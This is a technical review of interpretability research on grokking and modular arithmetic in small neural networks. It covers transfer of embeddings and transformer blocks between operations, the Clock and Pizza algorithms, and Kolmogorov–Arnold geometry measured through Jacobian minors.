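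Their transformers could learn addition to over 99% accuracy from 5,000 pairs, but reached that level on x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² only with 9,000 of the 9,409 pairs. With 8,000 pairs the accuracy was 97.4%, and with 7,000 it was 93.2%. These figures may not reflect any knowledge of the operation beyond its symmetry. A network that memorized its training pairs and learned only that the order of the inputs does not matter would get about 97.6% and 93.2% of the whole table right. The description of the test data is ambiguous, but the failed runs on addition also suggest that the accuracies include the training pairs. With 3,000 training pairs, or 31.9% of the table, the accuracy on addition was 33.5%. If the training pairs are included, a network with 9,000 pairs could pass the 99% threshold on x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² by memorizing them and swapping the inputs.

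## Experiments that transfer embeddings and transformer blocks between tasks

If addition and multiplication share their middle step, the part of a network that learned this step for addition should still work when copied into a network that is learning multiplication. Park and colleagues tested this prediction, and also whether an embedding learned by adding two numbers works for adding three. They judged success by how soon a network starts to generalize, which often happens surprisingly late on arithmetic tasks.

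### Grokking

A network that learns a small arithmetic table usually memorizes its training examples first and gets almost all other examples wrong. Much later, its accuracy on the other examples can climb to nearly 100%, often suddenly. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, followed a transformer with 48 blocks as it learned arithmetic modulo 97. It had memorized its training examples by step 1,000 (a step is one update of the weights), was starting to generalize around step 10,000 and had generalized by step 100,000.

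In Park and colleagues' experiments, the network receives a number, an operation sign, a second number and an equals sign, and predicts the result modulo 97. It has a width of 256 and two transformer blocks, each with four attention heads. A run counts as grokked if its test accuracy exceeds 99% within 100,000 steps. Each step uses 1,024 examples, so with 5,000 training pairs, 20,000 steps are about 4,000 passes through the data.

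### Copying the transformer blocks

Park and colleagues trained a whole network on one operation. They then copied its two blocks into a new network, froze them, and trained only a new embedding and classifier on a second operation. All the networks in this comparison had 5,000 training pairs. The ± figures are spreads between runs, presumably standard deviations.

| New task | Blocks from | Steps from scratch | Steps with copied blocks |
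|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 20,367 ± 13,414 | 3,939 ± 3,421 |
| x₁ / x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 35,543 ± 22,517 | 4,115 ± 3,452 |
| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ × x₂ | 11,647 ± 10,705 | 1,087 ± 642 |
| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ / x₂ | 38,879 ± 8,081 | 2,115 ± 1,288 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | x₁ + x₂ | 28,459 ± 9,470 | 2,635 ± 4,666 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | x₁ + x₂ | failed (77.0% accuracy) | 479 ± 107 |
| x₁² + x₂² + x₁ + x₂ | x₁² + x₂² | 755 ± 293 | 359 ± 50 |

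The average speedup ranges from about 2 times for the last task to 18 times for subtraction. The model never grokked the cube of a sum without transfer, but grokked it almost at once with transfer. Park and colleagues report an overall gain from transfer of almost five times in the abstract of the 2025 journal version.

### Copying the embedding

Park and colleagues tested whether one embedding works for any number of inputs by training a network on two numbers, freezing its embedding, and then training the other parts on three or four numbers. There are 912,673 possible triples, so 10,000 examples cover about 1% of them.

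They also used systems of equations. In a typical question, 2 + A = 5 and A + 4 = B, and the network has to find B, which is 7. The symbols A, B and "and" are new to the network, so they get trainable vectors alongside the copied ones for the numbers. In a final test, the training triples contained only the numbers 0 to 79.

| Task | Training examples | Steps from scratch | Steps with copied embedding |
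|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 10,000 | failed (32.2%) | 29,491 ± 22,414 |
| | 100,000 | 22,186 ± 25,305 | 3,039 ± 5,478 |
| | 300,000 | 42,018 ± 13,873 | 10,303 ± 10,661 |
| Multiplying three numbers | 10,000 | failed (25.7%) | 11,867 ± 7,080 |
| | 100,000 | failed (54.9%) | 1,087 ± 380 |
| | 300,000 | 36,852 ± 46,539 | 2,591 ± 407 |
| Adding four numbers | 100,000 | failed (63.6%) | 3,559 |
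| Multiplying four numbers | 100,000 | failed (67.1%) | 1,737 |
| Systems with addition | 50,000 | failed (85.6%) | 3,075 ± 1,853 |
| | 100,000 | failed (91.9%) | 41,615 ± 29,826 |
| Systems with multiplication | 50,000 | 49,965 ± 29,621 | 6,535 ± 3,708 |
| | 100,000 | 47,209 ± 36,305 | 5,183 ± 710 |
| Adding three, 80 tokens | 10,000 | failed (26.4%) | 61,034 ± 25,437 |
| Multiplying three, 80 tokens | 10,000 | failed (28.7%) | 10,679 ± 2,837 |

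Park and colleagues take the results with 80 tokens as evidence that the model "actually understands arithmetic rules". But the comparison favours the copied embedding, which already has useful vectors for all 97 numbers. The network trained from scratch gets no examples containing 17 of these numbers, and about 44% of all triples contain at least one of the 17. If the test triples include them, which the paper does not make clear, the network trained from scratch could not have reached 99%. The other network's success would then be impressive in a narrower sense, because its blocks would be handling numbers absent from their training data.

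### How reliable the numbers are

Park and colleagues do not state how many runs each average includes, and the spreads are often about as large as the averages. Some results are also odd. For example, with the copied embedding, the model took 3,075 steps to learn systems of addition equations from 50,000 examples but 41,615 steps from 100,000.

Models trained from scratch to add three numbers, using 100,000 examples, grok at step 22,186 on average, but their average final accuracy is only 75%. Some runs must have failed, so the average step presumably covers only the successful ones, which makes training from scratch look faster than it was.

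The results from scratch also differ between experiments. In a separate test on commutative operations, Park and colleagues added a swapped copy of each training pair. Without the swapped pairs, this test should match training from scratch in the block experiments, but the averages are quite different:

| Task, 5,000 examples | From scratch, swapped-pair test | From scratch, block test |
|---|---|---|
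| x₁ + x₂ | 27,167 ± 28,853 | 11,647 ± 10,705 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 32,839 ± 0 | 20,367 ± 13,414 |
| x₁² + x₂² + x₁ + x₂ | 3,374 ± 3,110 | 755 ± 293 |

A spread of exactly zero suggests a single run. Several other entries in the swapped-pair test also have zero spread, including one where the swapped pairs doubled the time to learn addition, from 15,359 steps to 31,699. For the last task in the table, the two results from scratch differ more than fourfold, while copying blocks gave only a twofold speedup. An overall figure like "almost five times" therefore means little, though chance is less likely to explain the largest effects, such as the drop from 38,879 to 2,115 steps for subtraction.

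Even if the speedup is real, it does not show why the copied blocks help, because they all came from an operation of the matching kind. The theory also predicts that some transfers should not help. For example, blocks that add the codes of two numbers with equal weights should be useless for subtraction. Park and colleagues do not report testing any such mismatched transfer, or testing frozen random blocks.

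Without these controls, two simpler explanations remain possible. Blocks trained on any modular arithmetic task might help with another, for instance because their attention already picks out both numbers. Freezing the blocks could also favour a general rule, regardless of what they compute, because it leaves fewer trainable weights for memorizing the training pairs.

### Transfers between mismatched operations

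*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports many of the missing comparisons. The paper first appeared in February 2024 as *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic*, three months before Park and colleagues' paper. Park and colleagues cite it as the work closest to their own but call its theoretical foundation "questionable".

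Furuta and colleagues also worked modulo 97, but their transformer had one block and embeddings of 128 numbers. They froze either a copied embedding or a copied block, trained the rest for up to 300,000 steps, and averaged three runs. They varied the size of the training set from 30% to 90% of all pairs. The table compares some of their results with the pattern of shared parts that Park and colleagues derived.

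| Copied part | From | To | Should it help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Addition | Subtraction | Yes | Faster |
| Embedding | Addition | Multiplication | No | Hindered learning |
| Block | Addition | Multiplication | Yes | Faster with little data |
| Block | Addition | Subtraction | No | Failed |
| Block | Subtraction | Subtraction | Yes | Failed |
| Block | Addition | 2x₁ − x₂ | No | Needed less data |
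| Block | Addition | (x₁ + x₂)³ | Yes | Failed |

The embedding results fit the pattern. Addition and subtraction helped each other, and both conflicted with multiplication. General benefits of pretraining cannot explain this, because the mismatched embeddings were worse than no pretraining. Furuta and colleagues found that networks grokked all three operations even with a frozen random embedding. One likely reason is that 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions point in independent directions, so the next layer can rearrange them freely. A trained embedding may have squeezed the numbers into a few directions that suit only its own operation. However, *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) describes a network in which freezing a random embedding suppressed grokking on modular addition.

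The block results are much less consistent with the theory. A new network given a frozen subtraction block failed to learn even subtraction. A block and its embedding adapt to each other during training, so training a new embedding may not produce one that suits the old block. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two operations need different middle steps.

Successful transfers are also ambiguous. A frozen addition block reduced the data needed for 2x₁ − x₂ from 40% of the pairs to 30%. This operation needs unequal weights and a minus sign, so the network must have treated its two inputs differently. It could do so because its answer is taken from the second number's position, which gives that number an additional, direct route to the classifier. Park and colleagues' networks have an equals sign after the second number, which may make it easier to treat both numbers equally.

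The two papers report conflicting results for the cube of a sum. Park and colleagues' network failed to learn it from scratch with 53% of the pairs but learned it in 479 steps with blocks transferred from addition. Furuta and colleagues' network learned it from scratch with 30% of the pairs, and a frozen addition block prevented it from grokking with any amount of data they tried. Park and colleagues' most striking result therefore depends on details of the network that the theory does not cover. Across the 16 more complex operations that Furuta and colleagues tested, a frozen addition block reduced the data needed for seven, made no difference to two, and made seven harder or impossible to learn.

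Networks trained on several operations at once could use a single embedding for addition, subtraction and multiplication. This embedding combined the patterns that networks develop for each operation separately. It is closer to the theorem's universal inner map, but learning it took more training data than learning one operation. Joint training with x₁² + x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)² also helped networks learn x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which is hard to learn alone. The hard operation is the average of the two easier ones, so a network could combine their results.

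### Random blocks

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's two blocks at random weights and trained only the embeddings and the final layer. On addition modulo 199, networks of width 1,024 reached 100% test accuracy, and their number embeddings formed circles, as in fully trained networks. Training only the embeddings gave a test accuracy of 1.2%, and training only the final layer gave 0.4%.

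A frozen block can therefore support modular addition without having learned to sum, because with enough random features the embedding and the final layer can adapt to whatever the block computes. This makes successful block transfer weaker evidence that the tasks share a summation step.

Zhong and Andreas's experiment is not a direct control for Park and colleagues' results. Its networks were four times as wide and trained on 95% of all pairs, and it did not compare learning speeds. At width 16, random blocks gave only 1.3% accuracy, while full training gave 97.2%. Blocks learned from another operation might still work much better than random ones at width 256.

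Zhong and Andreas also found some evidence that freezing the blocks discourages memorization. They tested how well networks of width 128 could memorize a table of random answers. Fully trained networks memorized 80% of it, while those with frozen random blocks memorized only about 5%.

### Embedding transfer since 2024

Later work supports embedding transfer more clearly than block transfer. Xu, Ni and colleagues (*Let Me Grok for You*, 2025) trained an MLP on a quarter of all pairs of numbers modulo 113, using different fixed encodings of the numbers. When each number had its own entry, the network generalized long after it had memorized the training pairs. With sines and cosines, which place the numbers on circles, it memorized and generalized at the same time. Binary digits shortened the delay for addition but not for multiplication, as one would expect if the two operations need different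 embeddings.

A good embedding is not usually available in advance, so Xu and colleagues first trained a small network and used its embedding as a starting point for a large one. They took the embedding from an MLP that had reached only 30% test accuracy and put it into a transformer with eight blocks. Training both networks took 74 seconds in total, while training the transformer without this embedding took 393 seconds. So an embedding can be useful in a network whose middle part is completely different. But both networks learned the same operation, so the experiment does not test which parts different operations share.

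*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) better controls for the general benefits of pretraining by comparing networks that had grokked modular addition with networks that had trained on it without grokking. The researchers froze each network's internal representations and trained a linear classifier on them to predict differences instead of sums. Accuracy was higher with the networks that had grokked, so training on related examples does not explain the whole benefit.

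*Beyond Embedding Transfer* (Jia, 2026) reports the most detailed test of separate parts. Jia trained one-block transformers on x₁ + x₂ modulo 113 and copied different combinations of their parts into networks learning 2x₁ + x₂ from 20% of the pairs. Training could still change the copied parts. Each combination had 12 runs. A run succeeded if its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed at 90% or more for 21 checks, 50 steps apart. Failed runs count as taking 30,000 steps.

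| Copied parts | Successful runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Block | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Classifier | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and classifier | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Embedding and block | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| Block and classifier | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

The theory would predict the results for single parts, because the new operation can use addition's embedding and outer function and needs only different weights in the sum, 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 1. But the block became useful once another part was copied with it, so it must have contained more than a sum with the wrong weights. With two blocks, the embedding mattered more. When Jia copied everything except the embedding, only 2 of 12 runs reached 95% accuracy within 10,000 steps. All 12 did when Jia copied the embedding and classifier,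 taking 1,283 steps on average, and copying the blocks as well reduced the average to 158.

Jia also controlled for the size of the copied weights. Trained weights are often larger than random ones, so Jia rescaled each copied part to the size of the random weights it replaced. Without rescaling, training with the copied embedding took 18,033 steps instead of 4,221. Park and colleagues report no such adjustment, so differences in weight size may have affected their results.

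Jia's experiments with pictures of handwritten digits included a control with random weights. The original task was to add two digits modulo 10, and the new one was to double the first digit before adding. Test accuracy over the first 1,000 steps averaged 64% when the network was trained from scratch, 71% when it started with random weights as large as the trained ones, and 87% when it started with the trained weights. Most of the early benefit therefore came from what the original network had learned. When Jia copied everything except the part that encodes the pictures, the average fell to 45%, worse than training from scratch.

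Copied parts can also speed up early learning but lower the final accuracy. Jia trained networks to combine permutations of five objects and then to compute a·b·a⁻¹, where the order of the factors matters. One design reached 98.5% accuracy when trained from scratch. With a copied embedding and classifier, it learned faster at first but reached only 86.0%, and with all parts copied it reached 66.1%. Larger networks lost much less accuracy.

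The first time a network passes an accuracy threshold can also be misleading, because accuracy may fall later. In Jia's two-block networks with all parts copied, accuracy on 2x₁ + x₂ fell from 97.8% to 19.2% during further training. Restoring the blocks to their earlier state raised it to 65.5%, while restoring the embedding and classifier did not help. Park and colleagues counted the steps until a network first exceeded 99% accuracy, so their counts do not show whether it stayed there.

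## What trained networks do with their embeddings in modular addition

Transfer experiments can show that a copied part is useful, but not what it computes, so researchers have also examined the embeddings and hidden units of networks that learned modular addition. Many of these networks arrange the numbers in circles. Researchers still disagree about how the networks combine two points on a circle, which determines whether any part of a network acts as a sum.

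### A network with the sum built in

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies a toy network that computes Dec(E_a + E_b), where E_a and E_b are trainable embeddings of the two numbers and the decoder Dec is an MLP. The sum-decomposition is built into the network, so the experiment shows which embeddings training finds for it.

For addition without a modulus, networks that generalized spaced the embeddings of the numbers evenly along a line. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training data and 5 + 9 is not. Because the spacing is even, E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, so the decoder receives the same vector for both pairs and outputs 14 for both. Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues counted what fraction of the possible parallelograms the embeddings formed, and the accuracy they predicted from the parallelograms closely matched the measured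 accuracy.

They also explain where the parallelograms come from. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different vectors, any two training pairs with the same total must have the same summed embedding. Each match gives a linear equation the embeddings must satisfy, and with enough equations the only solutions are equally spaced points on a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, which form 55 unordered pairs, their theory predicts that the embeddings will form a line once the training data contain about 40% of the pairs. The time real networks needed to form the line also changed sharply near 40%.

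Modular addition cannot work in quite this way. If E_a + E_b depended only on a + b modulo p, the step from each embedding to the next would be the same, including the step from p − 1 back to 0. These p equal steps would add up to zero, so each step would be zero and all the numbers would share one embedding. The decoder therefore has to give the same answer for some different values of E_a + E_b. With two-dimensional embeddings, the toy network put the numbers on a circle and its decoder divided the plane into slices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their parallelogram theory would need a different notion of distance to cover this case.

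### Adding two points on a circle

Park and colleagues found circles in transformers that did not have the sum built in. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Along the first two of these directions, the 97 number embeddings of a network trained on addition form a circle, with similar angles between consecutive numbers. The embeddings of a network trained on multiplication also form a circle. Nguyen explains that others had missed this kind of order because the embeddings for multiplication seem to contain waves of every frequency unless one first sorts the numbers by their discrete logarithms.

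Park and colleagues take the circles as support for their formula and its match with the transformer, but the formula adds phases, not points on a circle. Adding the points for x₁ and x₂ as vectors gives

e^(2πix₁/p) + e^(2πix₂/p) = 2cos(π(x₁ − x₂)/p) · e^(πi(x₁ + x₂)/p).

The sum has length 2|cos(π(x₁ − x₂)/p)|. It points at the angle π(x₁ + x₂)/p, halfway between the two phases, or in exactly the opposite direction if the cosine is negative. Squaring the sum as a complex number doubles its angle, which also removes the uncertainty about the direction:

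(sum)² = 4cos²(π(x₁ − x₂)/p) · e^(2πi(x₁ + x₂)/p).

Modulo 7, for instance, the sum of the points for 4 and 5 has length 1.80 and an angle of 231.4°. Doubling the angle and removing a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the phase of 2. For odd p the length is never zero, so this is an exact sum-decomposition. It fails modulo 12, because the points for 0 and 6 sum to zero and so do those for 1 and 7, but the answers are 6 and 8.

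The signal can still be very weak when p is odd. With p = 97 and inputs that differ by 48, the sum has a length of about 0.03, compared with a maximum of 2. Squaring reduces this to about 0.001, compared with a maximum of 4. Before squaring, the length is below a tenth of its maximum for 6 of the 97 possible differences.

A network with several circles can use one where another is weak. On a circle of frequency k, consecutive numbers sit k positions apart and the length is 2|cos(πk(x₁ − x₂)/p)|. For inputs that differ by 48, a circle with k = 2 gives a length of 1.999.

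### Clock and Pizza

In January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, described a network that multiplies points on a circle instead of adding them. It was a transformer with one block, trained on 30% of all pairs modulo 113. Its embeddings contained waves of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five. For each of these, the attention layer and the MLP together compute

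cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β,

where α and β are the phases of the two inputs. Attention can contribute to the products because it scales one number's vector by a weight that can depend on the other number. The result is the point for x₁ + x₂, and its length does not depend on the difference between the inputs. The last layer then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(x₁ + x₂ − c)/p) for each frequency and adds the scores. Only the correct answer gets the maximum score on every circle.

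Nanda and colleagues found that the last layer depends almost entirely on ten directions in the MLP's output, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas above explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction. Keeping only these directions halved the network's loss, a measure of its error, while removing them made the loss worse than that of random guessing. This is strong evidence that the network computes the sine and cosine of the summed phases, but it does not show how much of the multiplication takes place in attention and how much in the MLP.

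In June 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza. They worked modulo 59 and made the attention weights constant in some transformers, so that attention could only add. The embeddings still formed circles. The MLP then doubled the angle of the summed embedding using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units:

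|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

This is exact when t is a multiple of 45°, but at 22.5° it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. Using more units at other angles reduces the error. Zhong and colleagues counted 44 units for a single circle in a simpler network without attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how an MLP can perform this computation by interpreting its units as a numerical integral, with each unit supplying the value at one angle.

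The name comes from the slices of the circle. For a fixed answer, the midpoints between the two embeddings all lie on a line through the centre, and the decoder has to determine which line a midpoint is closest to. On one circle, the Pizza gives the answer c the score

|cos(πk(x₁ − x₂)/p)| · cos(2πk(x₁ + x₂ − c)/p).

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. Their measure, "distance irrelevance", is the average spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza.

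A second test, called "gradient symmetricity", checks for summation. If a network's output depends only on E_a + E_b, a small change to E_a must have the same effect as the same change to E_b. The test measures how closely the directions of these two effects agree. It ignores their size, so a weighted sum with two positive weights would also pass.

| Test | Constant attention (Pizza) | Standard attention (Clock) |
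|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, with most errors on pairs of inputs that lie almost opposite each other on the circle.

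This network also had three extra circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main circles. When a pair lies almost opposite on a main circle, its sum on the extra circle is long and points directly away from the correct answer's position on the main one. The last layer can therefore find the answer by reversing the sign, without doubling any angle. The extra circles mattered little by the end of training, since without them the network still reached 99.7% accuracy. (The paper does not explain why this figure differs from the 91.4% in the table.)

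As Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to standard, networks changed from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks changed later. The boundary is not strict, because after several attempts they also found a Pizza in a network of width 1,024 with standard attention. In one network with standard attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. Adding an equals sign to the input, as in Park and colleagues' networks, made little difference.

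Only 34% of the successful one-block networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four blocks did. In one of the networks that failed, the embeddings varied mainly along a line, with the numbers in a rearranged order. A line is closer than a circle to Park and colleagues' formula, in which phases lie on a line. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, so it is unclear whether the networks add positions along the line.

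### Attempts to unify the two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary MLPs all follow one general scheme. In each of them, a typical unit in the first hidden layer receives roughly

cos(θ₁ + α) + cos(θ₂ + β),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the phases of the inputs on one circle, and α and β are constants for that unit. This is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so together with the activation function it has the shape of one term in the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula. In an MLP, or with constant attention, the design guarantees such a sum, and training only determines that its parts are waves. With standard attention the sum itself is a finding.

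They compare the scheme to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle similarly narrows down the possible answers, though only approximately when the modulus is prime. A few circles are enough, since by their bound four random frequencies modulo 97 have at least an even chance of scoring the correct answer above all others by a tenth of the maximum score.

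Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. If α = β for a unit, its input is

cos α · (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂) − sin α · (sin θ₁ + sin θ₂),

which depends only on the two coordinates of the summed embedding. If α and β are unrelated, the units together need all four coordinates of the two points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined groups of hidden units that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, used four dimensions about equally.

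They also trained 703 networks of each design and measured how far apart the designs were. A distance of 0 means identical distributions:

| Designs compared | By where units respond most | By gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and standard attention | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Built-in sum and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| Built-in sum and standard attention | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Side-by-side inputs and standard attention | 0.17 | 1.24 |

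The first measure supports the paper's claim that the two kinds of attention lead to nearly the same solution. By the second, which tests summation more directly, they are far apart. The paper's appendix concludes that transformers with attention are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with its main text. It also reports that, with standard attention, some units receive an additional wave in x₁ + x₂, which a sum of separate functions of the inputs cannot produce. Attention therefore does some multiplication. Even a small product could matter for inputs that are almost opposite, because their summed embedding is close to zero. This might explain how a network can look like a Pizza before its MLP and still produce the Clock's scores.

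The dispute over names continues. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) still describe the standard one-block transformer as a Clock, though they note that other setups can lead to other algorithms.

The mechanism is easier to see when the network's design includes the sum of the embeddings. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an MLP to add modulo 23, using the sum of the two numbers' embeddings as input. Each of its 512 hidden units settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. In each unit, the phase of the wave in the output weights was twice the phase in the input weights, so the doubling of angles is visible in the weights.

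A single unit gives a poor answer, but units with evenly spread phases cancel each other's errors. If the activation function is a square and all frequencies have equal weight, adding the units' outputs gives the correct answer a score of 10.5 for any two different inputs, up to a common scale. The wrong answers 2x₁ and 2x₂ get 4.75 each, and every other answer gets −1. The correct answer scores higher by the same margin even for pairs that are almost opposite on one of the circles, so this sum-decomposition works for every pair.

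### Whether the block acts as the sum

These findings suggest that the sum corresponds more closely to the attention layer than to a whole transformer block, and the outer function to the MLP together with the classifier. In a Pizza, the attention layer adds the embeddings, but the MLP in the same block doubles the angle, which is most of what the outer function computes. The classifier only compares the result with the possible answers. The match between attention and the sum is approximate, because standard attention also does some multiplication.

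*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar division in a transformer that looks up the values of variables before adding them. Attention brings the values together, and the MLP in the second layer does the modular addition. The input to one of the MLP's units almost perfectly matched a theoretical construction with frequency 11.

This division suggests another reason why blocks transferred successfully between addition and multiplication. Doubling an angle is the same operation on a circle of 97 numbers as on a circle of 96, so a copied block could do part of the decoding as well as compute the sum.

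It is unclear where Park and colleagues' own networks compute the sum. These have two blocks and an MLP classifier, and any of the three could double the angle. Larger networks can spread the computation even more widely. Zhang and colleagues skipped the attention heads in different parts of their 48-block transformer after it had generalized. Skipping those in the middle third made almost no difference, but accuracy collapsed when they skipped those in the first or last third.

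### What a circle can establish

A circle of embeddings shows that a network has learned the cyclic order of the numbers, but not how it combines them, because circles appear whether the network adds the embeddings, mixes them with attention or passes them side by side to an MLP. Zhang and colleagues found that the embeddings of a network learning subtraction also concentrated on a few frequencies, although subtraction needs a minus sign in the sum.

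The reason may lie in the symmetry of the task. Increasing one input by 1 moves every answer one place around the clock. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the statistics driving the first stages of training in a two-layer network have this symmetry. As a result, waves of different frequencies grow almost independently. Under simplifying assumptions, He and colleagues prove that the frequencies compete within each unit, and that the winner has the best combination of a large initial size and well-aligned phases.

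*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a network with one hidden unit does not always lead to a single frequency.

The parts also develop in a different order than in the theorem's proof, which constructs the inner map first and then fits the outer function to it. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the circle in the last layer usually becomes visible before the one in the embeddings has settled.

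Learning addition also does not determine which vector represents each number. Riemenschneider and Frank prove that renaming every input x as kx + δ, and every answer c as kc + 2δ, keeps every equation true. Modulo 113 there are 12,656 such renamings. They trained a single transformer on addition in two artificial "languages" that used different tokens for the same numbers. The network stored the answers for both languages in nearly the same few dimensions, but its two vectors for the same answer were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. When the network also had to find the larger of two numbers, which depends on their ordinary order, the similarity rose to 0.843.

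## Looking for the proof's geometry in trained networks

The circles in modular-addition networks reflect the symmetry of one kind of task. The proof of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem suggests a pattern that does not depend on the task. Freedman described this pattern, now called Kolmogorov–Arnold geometry, in the Jacobian of the inner map. Researchers have since measured it in ordinary MLPs, which were not designed with the theorem in mind.

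### Zero rows and minors

A hidden layer's Jacobian is the matrix of its partial derivatives at one point, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input. In the proof's inner map, most rows are zero, and which rows are zero depends on the point.

A k×k minor, or minor of size k, is the determinant of the entries in k chosen rows and k chosen columns. Minors of size 1 are the entries themselves. The absolute value of a 2×2 minor is the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks a small area of two inputs, as measured by two of the hidden units. Here are two possible Jacobians for a layer with two inputs and three hidden units:

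| Hidden unit | Jacobian A | Jacobian B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

In A, units 1 and 2 give the minor 2·3 − 0·0 = 6. The other two pairs include the zero row, so their minors are 0. This is the proof's pattern on a small scale. In B, all three minors have absolute value 1.

The participation ratio measures how evenly magnitude is spread across the minors. It is the sum of their absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With N minors it ranges from 1 to √N, and a low value means a few minors dominate. It is 6/6 = 1 for A and 3/√3, or about 1.73, for B, which are the minimum and maximum for three minors.

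Freedman and Mulligan also use a random rotation ratio to test whether the large minors belong to particular hidden units. They multiply the Jacobian by random rotations that mix the units, then divide the largest original minor by the average of the largest minors after rotation. In the example, the three minors act like the coordinates of an arrow in space, which a rotation turns without changing its length. The ratio is about 1.20 for A, whose arrow lies along an axis, and about 0.69 for B, whose arrow is equally far from all three axes.

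The contrast is greater for larger minors. Freedman and Mulligan calculated the ratio for size-3 minors with three inputs and seven units. It was 2.61 when three units each followed one input and the other four were inactive, and 0.84 with random Gaussian entries.

These measures treat each hidden unit as a separate coordinate, which makes sense because each unit applies its activation function separately. But Freedman warned that information may not line up with single units. For example, a network that classifies four kinds of animal may place them at the corners of a tetrahedron in its last hidden layer, tilted at any angle to the units' axes. Measures based on small minors could easily miss such a structure.

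### Freedman and Mulligan's experiments

Freedman and Mulligan trained MLPs with three inputs and one hidden layer of 4, 8, 16 or 32 units. The units used the GeLU activation function, a smooth version of ReLU whose slope is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for very positive ones. They trained each network on 1,000 examples with inputs between −1 and 1, and did four runs for each combination of width and target.

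The main target was sin(πx₁)·sin(πx₂)·sin(πx₃). Freedman and Mulligan call it "xor", after the logical operation, because its sign depends on the signs of all three inputs. The other targets were a linear function with random coefficients and a list of random numbers.

In the comparison, the inner map is the hidden layer including its activation function, and the outer function is the weighted sum that follows. This differs from the theorem's formula because each GeLU unit mixes all three inputs before applying its function, and the outer function is linear. The experiment therefore tests only whether the Jacobian has a similar pattern.

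The measure of performance was R², the share of the target's variation that the network explains. The networks learned the linear function perfectly and explained at most 2% of the variation in the random numbers. For the sine product, R² rose from 0.38 with four units to 0.985 with 32.

No row of a trained network's Jacobian is exactly zero, so Freedman and Mulligan took their threshold from the untrained networks. A row counts as zero if its average absolute entry is below the level that only 1% of rows fall below before training. They set a matching threshold for larger minors. With three inputs, each set of three hidden units has a single size-3 minor, and about 3.1% of these minors count as zero before training. The results with 32 units were:

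| Target | Size-3 minors counted as zero | Participation ratio, size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% | 6.29 | 18.64 | 27.25 |
| Sine product | 12.3% | 6.08 | 13.26 | 16.24 |
| Linear | 3.7% | 6.31 | 18.64 | 26.62 |
| Random | 4.9% | 5.67 | 15.42 | 20.97 |
| Largest possible | 100% | 9.80 | 38.57 | 70.43 |

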